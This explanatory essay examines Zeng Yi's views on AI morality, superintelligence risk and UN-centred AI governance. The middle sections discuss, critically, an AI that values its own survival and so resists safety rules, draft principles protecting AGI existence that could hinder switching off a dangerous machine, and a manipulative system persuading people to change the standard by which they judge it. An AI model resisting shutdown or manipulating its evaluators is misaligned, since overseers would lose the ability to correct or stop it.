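| Vat to the side | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| C-shaped | 0.3% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Smash and detour | 3.5% | 0% | 100% | 99.7% |

The empathy term clearly produces the rescues. The only high figure without it came from the basic layout, where the agent smashed the vat to take a shortcut.

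The damage penalty worked less consistently. With nobody trapped, the full system left 99.2% of vats intact in the basic layout but only 66.6% in the C-shaped one, where the goal-only agent left 49.9%. So Tong and colleagues overstate the result when they say the agent avoids smashing empty vats.

This is a neat result on a toy problem, but it is weak evidence about superintelligence. The researchers wrote concern for the other figure into the agent's reward, so the agent did not develop altruism by itself. The method also assumes that what is bad for the agent is bad for everyone else. That is true when the harm is being stuck in a vat, but not when the agent is a machine whose needs differ greatly from ours. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the environment is too simple and that their mechanism does not depend on the agent understanding human morality, which Zeng thinks a moral machine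 needs.

### Who would check its morals?

If developers built an AI that seemed to care about people, they would still need to know whether it really did. Krueger told the Sanders panel that researchers cannot tell whether they have given a system the right values. He had recently asked a workshop of people working on this problem who thought it was solved, and nobody raised a hand.

Xia Yonghong (2025), a philosopher at Beijing Normal University, warns that values an AI generates for itself could be hostile to humans and threaten their survival. His solution is still close to Zeng's, since he wants humans and machines to benefit each other and recognize each other's values.

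Giving AI a self may also make it harder to control. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that a system that values its own survival will treat safety rules as outside constraints rather than its own laws. This partly supports Zeng, but it is also a reason not to build such a system. Zeng and colleagues expect AGI to ask for rights to privacy, dignity and existence, and their draft principles include protecting its existence. People who accepted those principles might find it much harder to justify switching off a dangerous machine.

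They reply that inner morality would supplement human control. Outside supervision would set "inviolable red lines" and settle moral dilemmas, while empathy would help the AI understand why the rules matter. They want to start now, while AI is still controllable, as parents teach a child before it grows up.

This plan is reasonable for current systems. But the argument for inner morality was that outside supervision would fail against superintelligence. Supervision would therefore be weakest when people most need it to check whether the inner morality worked. Letting AI help revise the shared values adds another difficulty, because a manipulative system could persuade people to change the standard by which they judge it.

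Zeng told the panel that a provably 100% safe AI may be impossible, citing Kurt Gödel and Turing. Their theorems do not quite show this, because they rule out only a general method for settling every question about every program. Engineers can still prove particular facts about particular systems. The harder problem is that nobody knows how to define "cares about people" precisely enough to prove that an AI does.

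He and his colleagues also admit that if either humans or AI fail to do their part, the whole effort to reach harmony fails. In his slides, Zeng calls aligning AI with human values "relatively easy" compared with getting humans to adapt.

### From short-term to long-term risk

In June 2023 Zeng wrote that short-term risks "seem much more pressing" and that starting early might be enough to deal with long-term ones. A month earlier he had told Wen Hui Bao that a six-month pause was necessary because large models could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks, but that six months was too short to prepare fully.

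By early 2026 he had reversed his emphasis. In the People's Daily interview he said that repeated cycles of attack, defense and evaluation could handle short-term risks properly, and that the "real challenge" was to align superintelligence with human expectations.

But his examples of short-term problems in that 2026 interview were privacy leaks and disinformation. In 2023, the short-term risk he had in mind was human extinction caused by a machine that does not understand life or death, and he did not say in 2026 that anyone had solved that problem. The interview was also about superintelligence, so he would naturally say less about current systems.

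His other remarks from the same period suggest a smaller change. In November 2025 he said current systems "already pose substantive threats to humanity", and in April 2026 he told Sanders that a misunderstanding of current AI could cause a catastrophe even without superintelligence.

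## His proposals for governing AI through the United Nations

Zeng thinks no country can make AI safe by itself, and he has been asking for a worldwide body to address this since June 2023. In an essay that month for the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, he used one sentence to propose a "Global AI Safety Committee" with every country taking part. He did not say who would run the committee, what it could order anyone to do, or whether it would belong to the UN.

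Six weeks later he put more detailed requests to governments directly.

### The Security Council briefing

The UN Security Council, which is responsible for international peace and security, held its first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023. The United Kingdom convened it, and its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, opened it as president. The verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), has three briefers: Secretary-General António Guterres, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Zeng, who said he was giving his "personal view". Besides warning about extinction, Zeng made five requests:

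1. The Council should consider setting up an expert working group on AI for peace and security.
2. Humans should control all AI-enabled weapon systems.
3. Humans should always make the final decision on using nuclear weapons.
4. Governments should not use AI to automate diplomacy, especially negotiations between countries.
5. The UN should play the central role in setting up a framework for AI development and governance.

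He argued that experts would be more flexible than diplomats and could more easily agree on scientific grounds, then help Council members decide. That is plausible for a technical question, such as how often a targeting system makes mistakes, but less so for how much control a state will give up over its own weapons. The group would also have answered to a Council of 15 members, five of them with a veto, rather than to a committee of all countries.

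Zeng wanted human control of all weapons that use AI to be "adequate, effective and responsible". He also warned against cognitive overload, where a machine gives its operator more to check than a person can manage. The warning is useful because an operator with two seconds to approve each target has little real control. Zeng proposed no treaty or deadline. At the same meeting, Guterres asked for a binding treaty by 2026, but only against autonomous weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law.

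His objection to automated diplomacy follows from his short-term extinction argument, since an AI negotiator might amplify deception and distrust between countries.

Clark, who spoke before Zeng, told the Council that sensible regulation starts with the ability to test an AI system, and that failed approaches start with "grand policy ideas" that nobody can measure. His warning applies to most of Zeng's list. For example, verifying that a human controls a weapon is much harder than counting missiles, because the owner can change the weapon's software after the inspector leaves.

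The Council does not appear to have formed the working group. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a late 2025 paper by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reviews the UN's work on AI at some length, from General Assembly resolutions to UNICEF's guidance on children, but lists no such group.

### The Advisory Body and the agency it did not recommend

Guterres had told the Council that he was convening an advisory board on AI, and Zeng became one of its members. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, the board had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from more than 2,000 nominations, and sat for 12 months from 26 October 2023. Members served in a personal capacity, so Zeng did not represent China or the Academy.

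The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The report represents a "majority consensus", and no member had to endorse every point. It therefore shows what a large and varied group could accept, not necessarily what Zeng himself thinks.

The body made seven recommendations:

- an independent scientific panel that would report every year on what AI can do and what the risks are
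- a policy dialogue between governments and other interested parties, twice a year
- an exchange where standards organizations could compare and debate AI standards
- a network of centers to train officials and researchers and give them access to computing power
- a global fund for countries that cannot afford these things
- a framework for the data used to train AI
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the rest

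None of these would have the power to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

The body's terms of reference also let it propose a new international agency for AI, but it decided against this for now. It wrote that the case for an agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far" and that governments had shown little appetite for an expensive new organization.

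It also explained why the International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model, is a poor fit for AI. Nuclear energy depends on particular materials, and states control much of what is needed to use them. The most powerful AI is spread across companies and countries, and AI weapons may be cheap to build and easy to hide.

The members did name developments that might justify an agency later: AI systems that nobody can control or contain, systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. Until then, experts would watch for these developments. But the members acknowledged that if governments wait for a threat to emerge, any response may come too late. Their example of how controls develop is chemical weapons, where the rules began with the Hague Convention of 1899 and led to a full treaty in 1993. Governments that started negotiating at the first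 signs of superintelligence would need to move much faster.

Zeng got part of what he wanted from this process. The policy dialogue resembles his committee of all countries, although it is meant for sharing good practice and discussing incidents. The report also gives the UN a coordinating role. But the AI office would focus on civilian uses, and three of Zeng's five requests to the Council concerned weapons or military security.

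### What governments have agreed to since

In August 2025 the General Assembly created two of the recommended bodies, the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It appointed the Panel's 40 members to three-year terms on 12 February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate.

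Zeng is not a member of the UN's AI Panel. Li (2026), in *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists*, reported that the two Chinese scientists on the list of candidates were Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang Jian, a cloud-computing expert at the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The Panel's job is to assess existing research and publish an annual report, and it cannot inspect laboratories.

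| What Zeng asked for in 2023 | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A safety committee of all countries | The Global Dialogue gives countries a place to talk about AI governance |
| A Security Council working group | Apparently never formed |
| Human decisions on nuclear weapons | Xi Jinping agreed with Joe Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control them, as MIRI notes |
| Human control of all AI-enabled weapons | No general treaty; the US treasury secretary said in November 2026 that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed humans should stay involved in military decisions, jacquesthibs reports |
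| No automated diplomacy | No known international rule |
| A central role for the UN | The Panel and the Dialogue exist, over American objections |

The two entries on military matters came from meetings between the American and Chinese presidents, outside the UN, and have little substance. China's short record of the November 2026 meeting adds few details, and a promise to keep humans "involved" is much weaker than the effective control that Zeng described.

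The American vote matters despite the lopsided count. The Panel can publish a report without US support, but any UN body would need US permission to check what the leading American companies are training.

### The case for the UN, and his doubts

Zeng chooses the UN mainly because he thinks it is the only institution that fairly represents every country. The Advisory Body's review of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN is good evidence for this. It found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of them. Only Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States belonged to all seven.

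Leaving out those 118 countries is unfair to them, but including them would not necessarily make AI safer. Few countries can build the most powerful systems, and an agreement among those few would cover most of the near-term danger from superintelligence. Zeng and colleagues point out, however, that models and data cross borders, so a gap in any one country's rules could become a global risk. That argument gets stronger as more countries learn to build advanced AI. For now, getting the United States and China to agree seems more important than including every country.

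In his November 2025 lecture at Yenching Academy, Zeng acknowledged that the UN is inefficient and short of resources, and said its job is to coordinate other efforts without replacing them. A month earlier he had told the state broadcaster that "we cannot expect one platform to solve all problems", according to CGTN's *Expert* (2025). He also wanted the UN to "inspire" groups such as the G20 and BRICS to contribute, a more modest role than the central one he had asked for in 2023.

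He went further when an audience member at the lecture asked about the dilemma facing AI governance. He answered that global governance was "at risk of failure" and that countries should agree on specific solutions instead of pursuing one unified system. He gave the example of technical standards for protecting privacy. Such standards might well be achievable, but they would not reduce the risk of extinction, which worries him most. To apply his advice to that risk, countries would have to agree on something like a common test for dangerous abilities or a rule about when to switch a system off.

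*Advancing a Global Framework* is far more ambitious. He co-led it with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge for the World Internet Conference that same month. It proposes a UN platform with a mandate from the General Assembly and some oversight power. International conventions could gradually place legal obligations on countries. Experts would handle routine risks, and the gravest would go to national leaders.

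The report also says that the world has no quick way to halt dangerous research or block a malicious deployment. According to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, it proposes emergency protocols that countries could activate once they had identified a catastrophic risk, including suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of models. This is the closest Zeng's work on the UN comes to the pause he supported in 2023, though that pause was a precaution that didn't depend on first identifying a danger.

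The lecture and the report can be reconciled, since countries could begin with narrow agreements and add powers later. But the report had around 40 contributors, including staff of Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, so some of its ambition may have come from people other than Zeng. The report also offers little to win over the United States, the country most opposed to UN oversight. It blames the decline in cooperation on unnamed countries that impose export controls and write rules in "small cliques", and American officials would easily recognize their own country in that description.

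### Whether he speaks for China

Zeng does not formally speak for China. At the Security Council, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, thanked him for his briefing and then gave the official position. Zhang called AI a double-edged sword and mentioned privacy, false information, inequality, jobs and misuse by terrorists. The United Nations' meeting summary, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, records no warning about extinction in Zhang's speech.

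On the role of the UN, though, Zeng and his government sound much alike. Singer and colleagues call the UN China's traditionally preferred venue for this kind of diplomacy. MIRI records that in January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned of "reckless competition" in AI and offered to discuss robust rules under the UN. Zeng used similar language in a September 2024 speech, *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation*. He credited China with leading a UN resolution on helping countries build their AI abilities. He called for a governance framework with the UN as its "main channel" and spoke of a "community with a shared future in cyberspace", a favorite phrase of Chinese diplomacy. He also criticized "small yard and high fence", the Biden administration's term for its technology controls. He asked China only to keep improving its policies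 and build more safety institutions.

State media have given him ample coverage. The Global Times printed his Security Council briefing the next day, including his warning about extinction. He made his remarks to CGTN on a program promoting China's Global Governance Initiative, but in the published excerpts he talked about the UN and did not praise the initiative. His appearance shows that the broadcaster found him useful, which is weaker evidence than an endorsement.

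CnAISDA, the national network for AI safety, is an example of Zeng working with the state while remaining distinct from it. Singer and colleagues trace part of its history to him. He announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. That September he showed a slide at the UN with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of the Chinese name CnAISDA used when it launched in Paris in February 2025. He was not its central figure, however. Tsinghua University supplies its address, phone number and many of its best-known experts.

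The network's main job is to represent China in international discussions. As of mid-2025 it did not test models itself, and it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own. Its leaders say the government supports it, but the exact relationship is unclear. Its founding proposals would put the UN at the center of global governance and set early-warning thresholds for AI that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks". These proposals are similar to Zeng's own views. But Singer and colleagues think the government backed the network mostly because it wanted to take part in international discussions, and they describe the experts' concern about catastrophic risk as a minority position in Chinese AI policy.

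Some of those experts also meet Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have produced several joint statements on existential risk. Singer and colleagues name the computer scientist Andrew Yao as one of the main conveners and say that the policy scholar Xue Lan signed two of the first three statements. Their profile of Zeng mentions other documents he signed but none of these statements, so his role in the Dialogues, if any, is unclear. He served on the expert advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio.

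Zeng differs from the official view most clearly on how serious the danger is. Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke writes in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that when fears of extinction surged in the United States that September, China dismissed them as "fearmongering".

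Officials do give the problem some attention. In 2021 the national governance committee, on which Zeng sits, published ethical norms requiring that AI always stay under human control. But in November 2025 a think tank under the industry ministry rated loss of control over AGI a "medium-low" priority, judging the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The newsletter also reports that China's lead AI regulator organizes the World Internet Conference, where Zeng presented his UN plan, and that the official accounts of the main sessions did not discuss AI safety.

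The gap has since narrowed. A November 2026 article in *Qiushi* warned of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI might develop goals that conflict with what people expect of it. According to jacquesthibs, the China specialist Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Zeng had given the Security Council much the same warning more than three years earlier. Some readers take the article as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy, and there is no evidence that Zeng was involved in it.
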